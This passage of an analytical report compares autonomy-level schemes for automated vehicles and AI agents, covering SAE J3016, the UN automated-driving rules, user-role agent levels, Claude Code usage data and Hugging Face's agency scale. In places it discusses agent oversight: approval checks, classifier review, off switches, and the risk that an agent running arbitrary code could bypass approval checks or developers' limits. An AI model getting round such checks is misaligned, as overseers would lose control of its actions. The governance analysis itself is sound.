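William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, argued that if Tesla was developing FSD Beta to drive without a human, as it said publicly, then J3016 made FSD Beta a Level 4 feature under test. Tesla's customers would then be the test drivers. The argument follows from J3016's rule for prototypes. The classification mattered in practice because California requires permits and crash reports for testing at Level 3 and above but not for selling Level 2 features.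 In January 2022 the DMV told Tesla that it was reconsidering its earlier acceptance of the Level 2 label, citing recent software updates, videos of dangerous use and NHTSA's investigations.

Tesla maintained that the feature it was releasing needed a driver's constant supervision and that any truly autonomous features would come later, as separate developments. J3016 supports this reading, since it assigns levels to features and a company may sell a Level 2 feature while working on a Level 4 one. Whether FSD Beta was a finished Level 2 feature or an unfinished Level 4 one depended on which of Tesla's plans applied to that feature. Neither an inspection of the car nor the switch to a neural network could have settled the question.

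In July 2022 the DMV filed a formal case about names rather than levels, accusing Tesla of misleading buyers with the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, that Tesla's warnings told drivers to stay attentive, and that the constitution protected its choice of words. An administrative judge ruled against the company in late 2025 and recommended suspending its California licences for 30 days. The DMV adopted the finding in December but gave Tesla time to correct its marketing first. Tesla said that no customer had come forward to complain. The company had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving, and in February 2026 the DMV announced that it had also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would not be suspended.

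The names were misleading because the feature was Level 2, so the judge could find against the names without finding the level wrong. The case is therefore not evidence against functional levels. It does show that a declared level does little to protect the public when the company declares it in letters to a regulator and gives the product a name that suggests something else.

In comments to NHTSA, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators (AAMVA, 2026), which represents state officials, suggested that recognised authorities designate each system's SAE level after an evaluation, record it in a global registry and mark it on the vehicle. This would reverse section 8.2 of J3016, which leaves the level to the manufacturer. Manufacturers would have to report any change of level, including one caused by a software update. The association also asked for "clear, testable criteria"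 for the boundary between Levels 3 and 4. The registry looks feasible, but the criteria would face the problem of the bridge without a shoulder.

### The 2026 UN regulations

AAMVA's comments concerned a set of UN rules. Like J3016, these rules define what they regulate by function, but they also require the manufacturer to prove its claims about the system.

The UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel texts on 24 June 2026. UN Regulation 185 is for countries, such as Japan and those in the EU, that require an authority to approve a vehicle type before sale and that recognise one another's approvals. The Global Technical Regulation (GTR) has a wider group of signatories, including the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the GTR is a template and each country decides whether to implement it.

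Regulation 185 can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, so no manufacturer has yet had to satisfy it. In the formal notice to governments, dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) called it a draft and allowed six months for objections. It will count as adopted, and enter into force, unless more than one-fifth of the parties object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* made the regulation sound more immediate, reporting that it would enter into force in about a month.

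#### The regulated function

According to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), the GTR defines an automated driving system as the "collective hardware and software" that can carry out the whole dynamic driving task (DDT) continuously. J3016's definition is close to this and also uses the word "collective". Both leave out the choice of destination and route. A chain of modules and a single network both qualify if they can carry out the whole DDT continuously.

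Features that do only part of the driving come under other rules. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer and control speed but "do not completely take over the driving task", according to UNECE (2024), the UN commission that hosts the forum, so the driver remains responsible. A feature like FSD (Supervised) belongs in this category and a robotaxi does not, however much code they share.

The new rules replace Levels 3, 4 and 5 with two categories. An ADSF-1 feature needs a fallback user, a person who can resume driving when the system prompts them, and an ADSF-2 feature does not. According to AUTOCRYPT, if the fallback user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a controlled stop, called a "mitigated risk condition". Under J3016, such an automatic stop is optional at Level 3.

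The adopted wording may not be firm enough on this point. In September 2026, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed an explicit requirement that the system abandon the handover and stop the car if the user is still not ready when the handover time runs out, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs.

#### What the manufacturer has to prove

The system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules contain few numbers for measuring this. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the law firm Sidley quotes one requirement of the draft GTR, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", and notes that the text sets no objective, quantitative performance requirements. The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March that the rules rely more on three other instruments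 than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

One of these is the safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the system is free of unreasonable risk. For example, the manufacturer of the Level 4 traffic-jam feature from the previous section might claim that the car reaches a safe stop after every relevant failure. The argument would list the kinds of failure, such as a blocked camera or a burst tyre, and explain how the car responds to each. The evidence would be results from simulation, test tracks and public roads. An assessor can challenge any part of the case, for instance by pointing out that the list omits a failure on a bridge.

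The manufacturer also needs a safety management system, the procedures and responsibilities the company uses to find and control risks from development until the vehicles leave service. Sidley describes periodic independent audits of this system, both internal and external. These audits examine the company more than the car. They can show that someone was responsible for reviewing failures on bridges and did so, but not that the reviewer's conclusions were correct.

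The third instrument is in-service monitoring. Manufacturers must monitor how their systems perform on the road, investigate and report safety-relevant occurrences, and use what they learn to revise the hazard analysis. Each vehicle carries a data recorder for automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the last amendments to the GTR, which require image recording from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it.

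Some of this monitoring can be done without knowing the software's architecture. In October 2026, the European Commission told the working group about tests of simple warning measures on SHRP2, a dataset from a study of human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the estimated time to a collision scored 0.832. Both measures need only the positions and speeds of vehicles, so a regulator could apply them to any driving software. However, automated systems may have quite different accidents from the human drivers in the dataset.

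Together these requirements fix much of what made J3016 hard to audit. A manufacturer that declares a feature able to stop by itself must now justify that claim to an authority. However, only authorities and their assessors can see the justification. AAMVA asked NHTSA to add independent third-party review and public summaries of safety cases, which suggests that it did not expect the UN text alone to provide them. The assessment rules also have gaps. A British paper from September 2026 lists requirements in Regulation 185 that have no provision for assessing them, and assessment provisions with no corresponding requirement.

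The same method would suit the library-upgrade agent. Its developers might claim that the approval version never submits a change without the user's consent. To support this claim about function, they would have to argue that every route to submission, including the general command line, passes through the approval check. They could hardly do this without describing the orchestration code, which means a good part of their evidence would be about architecture.

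#### How neutral the rules are

Supporters of the UN rules call them technology-neutral, including the automated-driving researcher Siddartha Khastgir in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026) and the lawyer Gardner in *UN automated driving regulation* (2026). They are right about the definitions and the driving requirements. The definition of the system names no component, the categories depend on whether a person has to be available, and the rule against causing collisions applies to any software. AAMVA observed that the draft specifies neither sensor configurations nor algorithms.

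The documentation requirements do extend to the design. Under the amended paragraph 5.3.1.16 of the GTR, the manufacturer must describe how a feature responds to failures, and the possible responses include fallback operation, redundancy, "diversity of systems" and switching functions off. Redundancy means having a spare, and diversity means having one of a different kind, so that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. Describing either requires saying what the parts are. Another new paragraph requires manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of every set of simulation tools they used. GlobalAutoRegs reports that guidance proposed by the European Commission in April 2026 would let assessors draw on the description of the system and its safety concept when they choose scenarios for their own confirmatory tests.

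None of this requires a manufacturer to build or keep a planner. The data recorder is compulsory, but it only records the driving. The evidence for approval includes architectural detail, but the category still depends on the fallback user.

A rule that applies equally to every design can still be harder for one design to meet. Under guidance that SAE proposed in May 2026, a manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause of any collision during approval testing and, if its system had contributed, provide evidence of how it had dealt with the causes in the final version. A company whose software has separate modules can often trace the collision to one of them. If the software is a single network, the company has to explain a decision that it may be unable to locate in the network or reproduce, which are the difficulties that Japan raised. It could retrain the network and show that the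 collision no longer occurs in simulation, but that is weaker evidence than a diagnosis because retraining may also have changed how the car behaves in other situations.

The working group has not decided what to do about this. Japan proposes to identify the issues with end-to-end systems first, then discuss possible requirements specific to them, and then consider amendments. The Netherlands prefers to regulate the manufacturer. Its October 2026 proposal for an "AI management system" would cover how manufacturers handle training data, develop and check models, and control changes, whatever the model's design. It would avoid special tests for AI products and reapproval for every model update.

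The Dutch proposal would keep the rules neutral about architecture, but it would add another audit of procedures to a framework that already depends heavily on them. Japan's proposal could produce more direct evidence about the networks, but it would require a rule that mentions architecture, so a manufacturer that replaced its modules with one network would face extra duties even though its feature stayed in the same category.

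## AI agent levels based on the user's role

The UN driving rules divide systems by whether a person has to be available to take over. Feng and colleagues similarly divide AI agents into five levels, each named after the user's role. The levels depend on the developers' design intent, as they do in J3016, but Feng and colleagues also propose a test that outsiders could run.

### The five roles

The table lists what the user can do at each level and the controls that developers must provide.

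| Level | User's role | What the user can do | Required controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plan the work and call on the agent for particular steps | Planning by the user; the agent acts only when invoked or after approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plan with the agent, edit its work, take over any part of it | Handover in both directions; a shared view of progress |
| 3 | Consultant | Give advice and preferences, request changes | A way for the agent to ask for detailed feedback, not just a yes or no |
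| 4 | Approver | Approve or reject consequential actions, supply passwords, help after a failure | Approval requests, with conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Read the activity logs and shut the agent off | An emergency off switch |

Neighbouring levels can be hard to tell apart. If the library-upgrade agent repaired a file badly, a collaborator could take over and rewrite it while the agent carried on elsewhere. A consultant would have to explain the problem and let the agent try again, because Level 3 may not let the user take over directly.

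At Level 4, the user is an approver and has less say over the content of the work than at Level 3. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At Level 3, the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At Level 4, it chooses a format itself and asks the user to confirm the choice. Agents at lower levels also ask for help when they need a password or get stuck, but a Level 4 agent contacts the user only for such blockers and for consequential actions. A Level 5 agent has to resolve every blocker without the user's help.

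The scale requires some software controls, such as an approval request or an off switch, but developers can add these to any of the three agent designs. As of June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at Level 1, Gemini Deep Research at Level 3 and the coding agent Devin at Level 4. Despite its name, OpenAI's Operator is at Level 2, where the user is a collaborator, rather than Level 1, where the user is an operator.

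A higher level does not mean a better agent. Feng and colleagues recommend Level 1 for high-stakes expert work and for people learning a skill, and suggest the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Users do not always know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent.

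### Levels for the library-upgrade agent

The approval versions of the library-upgrade agent are Level 4, because they involve the user only to approve consequential actions. The observer versions are Level 5. These levels are the same for all three designs.

The planner–executor design can stay at Level 4 even though it produces a list of steps that the user could read, because a Level 4 agent may display its plan as long as it does not seek feedback on it. The level would fall to 3 if the developers let the user comment on the list and had the planner revise it, and to 2 if the user could rewrite the list and take over some of the steps. A single-loop agent could offer the same options by writing its plan in an ordinary reply, and its level would change in the same way, because the level depends on what the user can do.

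In the orchestrator design, the lead model is the user of the repair agents it starts, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which can be another AI agent. If the lead model can only read the repair agents' reports and stop them, each repair agent is Level 5 relative to the lead model, while the whole system is still Level 4 relative to the person who requested the upgrade. Anyone who states a level for part of an orchestrator therefore has to say whose involvement it describes.

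### The assisted evaluation

Feng and colleagues argue that an agent's level can't be determined from ordinary benchmark scores, because autonomy is separate from capability. They accept code inspection as a low-effort preliminary check but say that it doesn't capture how the user and the agent interact. They propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by while the agent being tested works on benchmark tasks.

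1. The tester chooses the tasks and a success threshold, *T*.
2. The agent attempts the tasks without help. If it reaches *T* on all the main tasks, it is Level 5.
3. If it falls short, the user gives the kind of help an approver would give, such as approving or rejecting actions, and records it.
4. If the agent still falls short, the user adds a consultant's help in the next round, and becomes more involved each time until the agent reaches *T*.
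5. The tester reads the records from the successful round and assigns the level whose description they match.

Reaching Level 1 this way takes five rounds. To save time, the tester can start at the agent's probable level, then give less help if the agent succeeds or more if it fails.

Let *s*(*k*) be the agent's success rate when the user gives as much help as Level *k* allows. The test assigns the highest *k* for which *s*(*k*) ≥ *T*.

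Suppose a tester gives the library-upgrade agent 50 repositories and sets *T* at 80%. An upgrade succeeds if the program's tests pass and the agent submits the change. The tester also tries a consultant version, which asks the user which old features to preserve but decides for itself if nobody answers within ten minutes. The figures in this table are invented for illustration.

| Version | No help | With approvals | With advice as well | Level from the test | Level by design |
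|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0% | 84% | Not needed | 4 | 4 |
| Observer | 84% | Not needed | Not needed | 5 | 5 |
| Observer with a weaker model | 58% | 58% | 58% | None | 5 |
| Consultant | 82% | Not needed | Not needed | 5 | 3 |

In the first two rows, the test results match the design. The approval version fails every task in the unaided round because nobody approves installing the library. This round applies the earlier withheld-approval test to a whole benchmark.

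The weaker observer version never reaches the threshold because it has no way to receive help, so the test assigns it no level. Its design still makes it Level 5, since a developer can build an agent that consults nobody and often fails.

The consultant version has the opposite problem. Its developers designed it to ask for advice, but the test puts it at Level 5 because it succeeds often enough without any. The test would give the same result even if a user answered every question and shaped every upgrade. The result therefore doesn't establish that the "consultant" label is misleading, although one could argue that an agent that does not wait for an answer never depended on its user.

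Feng and colleagues say that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, but they design the test to find the "minimum level of user involvement *needed*" to pass the threshold. The involvement an agent requests depends largely on its design, while the involvement it needs also depends on its capability, the difficulty of the tasks and *T*. If the tester raised *T* to 90%, the approval version would no longer pass at Level 4, even though the agent had not changed.

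Architecture can affect the result of the proposed test in the same way, even though the definition does not depend on architecture. If the single-loop approval version succeeded on 84% of upgrades and the planner–executor version on 78%, only the single-loop version would pass at Level 4, although the user has the same role in both.

Testers could avoid this by reporting an agent's success rate separately from its level, which would depend on what the agent asks for and whether it waits for an answer. The levels aren't defined by the minimum help an agent needs, but that minimum is still worth knowing, because a buyer who leaves the weaker observer version unsupervised will have to deal with many failed upgrades.

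### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate. To get one, a developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which presents evidence that the agent behaves at a particular level and no higher. The autonomy case resembles the safety case in the UN driving rules. The body would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. Feng and colleagues suggest the issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

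For a certificate of this kind, the records of a test matter more than the scores. A score of 0% without help is good evidence for a Level 4 limit if the records show that the agent was waiting for approval, but it is no evidence if the agent could not repair the code, since the same agent with a better model might submit changes without asking.

A certificate would apply only to a given set of technical specifications, such as the model, prompts and tools, and to a given operating environment. Changing any of these could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to apply again, although the issuer could process minor updates quickly. The level's definition does not refer to a model, prompts or tools, but the certificate depends on evidence about how one agent behaved. Feng and colleagues give the example of a new tool for changing a database, which creates situations, not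 covered by the old tests, in which the agent might need to ask for approval.

Test results for driving software also stop applying when a company rebuilds the software, but an agent can change without any action by its user. Claude Code accepts short model names such as "opus", which on Anthropic's own service always refer to the newest version. A certificate for an agent that used this name could lapse the day Anthropic releases a new version.

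How much a new model matters depends on how the agent enforces its approval rule. If the library-upgrade agent asks for approval only because of an instruction in its prompt, a new model might follow that instruction less reliably. If the orchestration code blocks every submission until the user approves it, most of the old evidence still holds. To treat these cases differently, an issuer would need to know how the developers built the agent, even though the certificate would state only a user role.

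### How people use Claude Code

Levels based on design describe what users can do, which is not always what they do. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines users' actual behaviour, using millions of interactions from Claude Code and the company's public API, which customers use to build their own agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could not reliably link API requests into sessions, so for the API it analysed a sample of 998,481 individual tool calls.

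Anthropic did not try to infer how its customers had built their agents. If the company that runs the model has limited knowledge of an agent's architecture, an outside auditor could hardly apply a scale based on architecture to API traffic. Human involvement was easier to estimate, though only roughly. Claude read the context of each call, and a person appeared to be in the loop in 73% of them. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes falsely reported human involvement. Anthropic also could not see whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later.

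Claude also scored the autonomy of each tool call from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently). For example, automated cryptocurrency trades averaged 7.7, and retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for each score and recommends using the scores only for comparison. The scores do not correspond to the user-role levels, because an agent's independence on one call does not show whether its user could have approved, edited or stopped the work.

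Anthropic concludes from its Claude Code data that experienced users shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. During the study, in late 2025 and early 2026, the default settings required users to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.)

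None of the five levels describes a user who gives no approvals but can interrupt the agent and redirect it. Such a user can do more than an observer, who can only shut the agent off, and differs from an approver because the agent doesn't wait for approval. The closest role is consultant, except that the agent doesn't consult the user. Experienced users seem to do a good part of their work this way.

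A single agent can also give its user several roles in the same session. When Claude Code stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), which treats the user as a consultant. Another 12% of stops were to request missing credentials or access and 11% were to get approval, both of which treat the user as an approver.

The study also supports separating autonomy from capability. The longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds. The growth was steady across model releases. Anthropic would have expected sudden jumps if better models were the only cause, so it suggests that growing trust and more ambitious tasks also contributed.

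But turn length is a poor measure of autonomy, as Anthropic acknowledges. The orchestrator version of the library-upgrade agent uses sub-agents to make four repairs in parallel, so its turns could be shorter than the single-loop version's. It would then look less autonomous, even though its user does no more.

### Levels in the AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also applies the user-role levels to real products. It documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, with 45 items of information on each, including an autonomy level. Feng also led the work on the levels, so the Index is not independent support for them.

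The raters worked from public documentation, websites, demonstrations and papers, and explored the agents' interfaces where they could. They did not run experiments such as the assisted evaluation, and for open-source agents they read the documentation instead of the code. A second person reviewed every entry. Across all 1,350 entries, the reviewers found 37 discrepancies and settled them by discussion, but this total does not measure how often there was disagreement about autonomy. They also invited the developers to correct the entries, but only four agents' developers made substantive comments. This limited feedback is a weakness for levels based on design intent, since the developers know the intent best.

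Most of the results are ranges:

- Chat assistants were mostly at Levels 1 to 3. ChatGPT Agent, which can act on websites but asks before steps such as a checkout, was at Levels 2 to 4.
- Browser agents were at Levels 4 to 5. Staufer and colleagues found no approval steps in Perplexity's Comet comparable to ChatGPT Agent's.
- Platforms for building business agents were at Levels 1 to 2 while the customer designed an agent with AI help. The finished agents often ran at Levels 3 to 5, for example when an incoming email set them off.

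The raters could classify these products without access to the code, which is an advantage because 23 of the 30 are entirely closed-source. But some of the ranges are too wide to be useful. Claude Code is rated Levels 1 to 4, which excludes only the observer role. A range is accurate for a product with many settings, but a company deciding whether to allow Claude Code would need to know the level of the setting its staff will use.

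Some of the ratings are also hard to reconcile with the published definitions. The low end of Claude Code's range comes from its plan mode, which the raters compare to a simple chatbot. But in plan mode the agent investigates the code and drafts a plan for the user to revise. That is closer to Level 2 or 3 than to Level 1, where the user does the planning. HubSpot's Breeze agents are rated Level 5 when events trigger them automatically, but the Index also lists Breeze among four products with no documented way to stop an agent, and an off switch is the one control that Level 5 requires. The raters seem to have judged by how little the user does, without checking for the required controls.

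### Approval and planning as separate settings

Claude Code shows that a product's approval rules and its planning arrangement can change separately. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who has read a plan in plan mode can approve the same plan in two ways. The agent then either asks for approval of each edit or continues in auto mode, where a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user.

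The user can also choose which model does the planning. With the Anthropic setting "opusplan", the larger Opus model works in plan mode and the smaller Sonnet model carries out the plan, which is a planner–executor arrangement. With an ordinary model setting, one model does both. Combining the two choices gives four arrangements:

| | User approves each edit | Classifier reviews actions |
|---|---|---|
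| One model plans and executes | More user involvement | Less user involvement |
| Opus plans, Sonnet executes | More user involvement | Less user involvement |

The user's role differs only between the columns. The same product can also work as an orchestrator. In what Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, Claude writes a script for the task and runs it across many sub-agents in the background.

The separation is imperfect because plan mode is also one of Claude Code's permission modes, so switching it on changes both the planning and the user's powers. On a scale based on the user's role, the power to review the plan would count, but the change of model that "opusplan" adds would not.

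In auto mode, a classifier approves actions in place of the user. This approval does not count as user involvement under the definition that Feng and colleagues use, because the classifier did not request the work. Auto mode therefore raises the agent's autonomy, even if the classifier blocks more of the dangerous actions than the user would have. It also prompts Claude to keep working instead of asking clarifying questions, which reduces the user's role as a consultant. The user can still write rules that require their approval for certain actions, such as every submission, and so remain an approver for those actions.

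Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview that developers had to enable. In recent versions, interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default. Anyone who treats the default settings as Anthropic's design intent would have to raise Claude Code's level after this change, even if the agent's loop stayed the same.

### Separate levels for four stages

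A single level cannot describe an agent that does a lot of one kind of work and little of another. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this for automation in general in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). The model divides a task into four stages, based on a simplified account of how people process information:

1. Acquiring information
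2. Analysing it
3. Deciding what to do
4. Carrying out the decision

Each stage can have its own degree of automation. For the decision stage, the three researchers use a ten-point scale. At 1, the person receives no help. At 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At 6, the person has a limited time to veto the suggestion before the computer carries it out. At 7, the computer acts and then always informs the person. At 8, it informs the person only if asked, and at 10 it ignores the person.

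The table below applies the four stages to the approval and observer versions of the library-upgrade agent and to two simpler assistants. One assistant makes edits that the user dictates, and the other recommends repairs that the user then makes.

| Stage | Dictated edits | Advice only | Approval version | Observer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | User | Agent | Agent | Agent |
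| Analysing it | User | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| Deciding | User | Agent suggests, user decides | Agent, with user approval for installing and submitting | Agent |
| Carrying out | Agent | User | Agent | Agent |

The assistants in the first two columns are nearly opposites, but both leave the user in charge, so both would probably be Level 1 on the user-role scale. The four stages distinguish them. The ten-point scale also describes the other two versions more exactly. Installing the library is at point 5 for the approval version and at about point 8 for the observer version, because the observer can find out what happened by opening the logs.

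This scheme separates planning from execution without referring to a planner or an executor. The stages are kinds of work, and a component may do several of them. In the planner–executor design, the planner decides which functions to rename, but the executor also decides how to edit each file. If the user has the same powers in the single-loop design, the columns of the table stay the same.

The extra detail makes agents harder to rate. An agent goes through the stages many times in one task, and the user's share can differ between actions, such as editing a file and submitting the change, so an auditor would have to choose which actions to rate. The line between analysis and decision is also hard to observe when a model does both in one reply. An auditor can more easily check who had the final say over an action, which matters most for approval rules.

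### Governance frameworks from 2026

Two governance frameworks published in July 2026 build on the user-role levels. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* adopts the levels unchanged and rates Levels 1 and 2 as low risk, Levels 3 and 4 as medium and Level 5 as high. It then combines the autonomy level with scores on twelve other dimensions, such as data sensitivity and whether the agent's actions are reversible. An agent is in the high tier if it is Level 5 or scores high on any one of the other dimensions.

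Architecture affects ARC's result through one of these dimensions, "control authority". A standalone agent scores low, an agent that supervises others scores medium, and one that orchestrates "agent fleets" scores high. If no other dimension scored high, the single-loop approval version of the library-upgrade agent would be in the medium tier. The orchestrator version would be in the medium or high tier, depending on whether four repair agents count as a fleet.

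ARC also gives a multi-agent system the highest tier of any agent in it. If an assessor rated each repair agent separately and put it at Level 5 by treating the lead model as its user, the whole system would be high-risk even though a person had to approve the submission. A risk tier can reasonably account for extra agents, since they can spread errors, but here the tier could rise because of a mistake about who the user is. ARC's assessors would do better to rate autonomy for the system as a whole.

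*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that alters the levels for use at the oil company ExxonMobil. The paper objects that the user-role scale provides no procedure for assessing an agent's capability or the consequences of its actions. The framework therefore uses two scales. The capability level, from C1 to C5, describes what the system could do and sets an upper limit, while the allowed level, from A1 to A5, describes what the company permits. If the risk is unacceptable at one allowed level, reviewers consider the next one down. If it is unacceptable even at A1, the developers must redesign the system.

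The allowed levels still describe the human's role, but they divide it differently. At A1, a person calls on the agent for individual tasks. At A2, the agent only gives advice. At A3, it acts under supervision. At A4, it pursues goals within limits people set beforehand, and at A5, people set only policies. The approval version of the library-upgrade agent fits A3. The observer version might too, because A3 allows actions without approval if people can reverse them, and Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's repository changes as reversible. Installing malicious third-party code might not be reversible, which would be a reason to keep the approval requirement.

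Zheng and colleagues argue explicitly for leaving architecture out of the definitions, because levels based on architectural details could become obsolete or misleading as the technology changes. In both of their examples, a supervisor agent passes requests to specialised sub-agents, but the two systems have different levels. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data, and the company allows it to act under supervision, at A3. The other helps engineers interpret reports from oil and gas fields, and it may only advise, at A2, because mistakes could endanger people and are often irreversible.

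However, their capability ratings do depend partly on design. The data system is C4 because its supervisor breaks a goal into parts and has several sub-agents work on them in sequence, from finding a gap to diagnosing and repairing it. The engineering system is C3 mainly because its supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist. If that supervisor were redesigned to plan across several specialists, the system's capability rating could rise to C4, but the company could still keep the system at A2.

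## AI agent levels read from the program code

The user-role levels depend on what a person can do while an agent runs, which outsiders have to work out from tests or documentation. An auditor with the source code could try to read a level from the program instead. Two methods from around the start of 2025 do this. Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models and software, grades agents by how much the language model's output controls the program's flow. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examines five attributes of the orchestration code, including whether the agent consults a person.

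### Hugging Face's agency scale

Hugging Face published its scale with smolagents, a library for building agents. InfoQ's *Hugging Face Smolagents is a Simple Library to Build LLM-Powered Agents* attributes the reasoning behind the scale to the company's engineers Aymeric Roucher, Merve Noyan and Thomas Wolf. "Agency" here means how much the model's output influences which code runs next. The table below follows Hugging Face's current documentation, *What are agents?*. The code lines are simplified illustrations.

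| Stars | Name | What the model's output does | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Simple processor | Has no effect on the program's flow | `process_llm_output(llm_response)` |
| 1 | Router | Controls an if/else switch | `if llm_decision(): path_a() else: path_b()` |
| 2 | Tool call | Controls which function runs, and with what inputs | `run_function(llm_chosen_tool, llm_chosen_args)` |
| 2 | Multi-step agent | Controls whether the program continues | `while llm_should_continue(): execute_next_step()` |
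| 3 | Multi-agent | Starts another agent | `if llm_trigger(): execute_agent()` |
| 3 | Code agent | Is itself code, which can define tools or start agents | `def custom_tool(args): ...` |

Hugging Face uses the example of a website that sells surfing trips, which can be extended to the whole scale. A simple processor might summarise each customer's message, and the program would then always forward the summary to the sales team. A router would choose between showing a search bar and a contact form. With a tool call, the model would pick one function, such as a weather lookup, and fill in the place and date.

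A multi-step agent could help a customer who forgot their passport, may arrive two days late and wants to know if they can still surf on Tuesday. It would run in a single loop, checking the weather, the travel time and the staff schedule until it had an answer. A code agent would write a short program for the same job instead of requesting one prepared tool at a time. Its program could store the forecast, repeat a search or define a new tool.

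Like the J3016 levels, the stars do not measure quality. Hugging Face advises developers to write a fixed workflow whenever one can handle every request, because using ordinary code avoids a language model's mistakes.

### Changes to the ratings

The software engineering professor Miroslaw Staron copied the table from the launch announcement into a blog post, *Agents, agents, better agents…*. In January 2025, Hugging Face's *AI Agents Are Here. What Now?* adapted the scale to four stars for a discussion of ethics.

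| Type of system | At launch (out of 3) | Ethics version (out of 4) | Current (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Router | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tool call | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Multi-step agent | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Multi-agent | 3 | No separate rating | 3 |
| Code agent | Not listed | 4, as "fully autonomous agent" | 3 |

A multi-step agent had the top rating at launch and now has a middle one, although it works the same way. Hugging Face probably lowered the rating because it had added code agents and needed to show that they give the model more control than a loop over prepared tools does. But multi-step agents now share two stars with single tool calls, so a program that looks up the weather once and stops has the same rating as one that keeps choosing actions for hours.

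Anyone who reads that an agent has "three stars" needs to know which table the rating came from. Hugging Face never presented its table as a standard, so it had less reason than SAE International to keep each level's meaning stable.

### The argument against fully autonomous agents

The four-star version became the basis of a policy argument. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and execute its own code "beyond predefined constraints". Its table gives the code for this level as `create_code(user_request); execute()`.

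Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. At each higher level, the agent needs less input from its user and the developers write less of the code that it runs.
2. People therefore have less control over what the agent does, and several kinds of risk increase.
3. At the first four levels, developers can still limit the damage because they control the code available to the agent. They could block its communication with third parties, for example.
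4. An agent that writes and runs new code can cause security breaches that its developers did not foresee, and may be able to get around the limits they set.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to outweigh these harms, so developers should build semi-autonomous agents instead.

To support the second step, Mitchell and colleagues collected claims about agents from research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. They sorted the claims under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety, and considered how higher agent levels would affect each one. They concluded that risks to privacy, safety and security rise with each level, while for efficiency and assistiveness both the benefits and the risks rise. These conclusions rest on structured argument, since nobody compared the harm done by agents at different levels. They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated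 that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

Some researchers want fully autonomous AI because they expect artificial general intelligence to help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over artificial general intelligence too.

The weak point is the link between the levels and human control. The table's "Who's in Control?" column names a human at the lower levels and the system at the top. In the January version of the table, Hugging Face named the developer instead of a human, which is more accurate because each level describes how much the developer decided in advance and has little to do with the user. Yet the paper concludes that risk grows with the control a *user* cedes.

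Developers and users can give up control independently of each other. Mitchell and colleagues mention that an agent with access to a bank account could drain it. It would need only one prepared payment function, which is a two-star tool call, and could make the payment without asking anyone. The approval version of the library-upgrade agent gets four stars because it writes new code and runs it when testing its repairs, but it can't submit anything until the user agrees.

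The top level does identify an important security risk, since an agent that can run any command might bypass the approval check. The written definition's words "beyond predefined constraints" seem to allow for barriers that prevent this, so an agent that runs its code in a sealed environment might not count as fully autonomous. But it would still match the code line in the table, which makes any coding agent that edits a program and runs it fully autonomous, including mini-SWE-agent. The recommendation would then rule out ordinary coding agents, including many that ask for approval.

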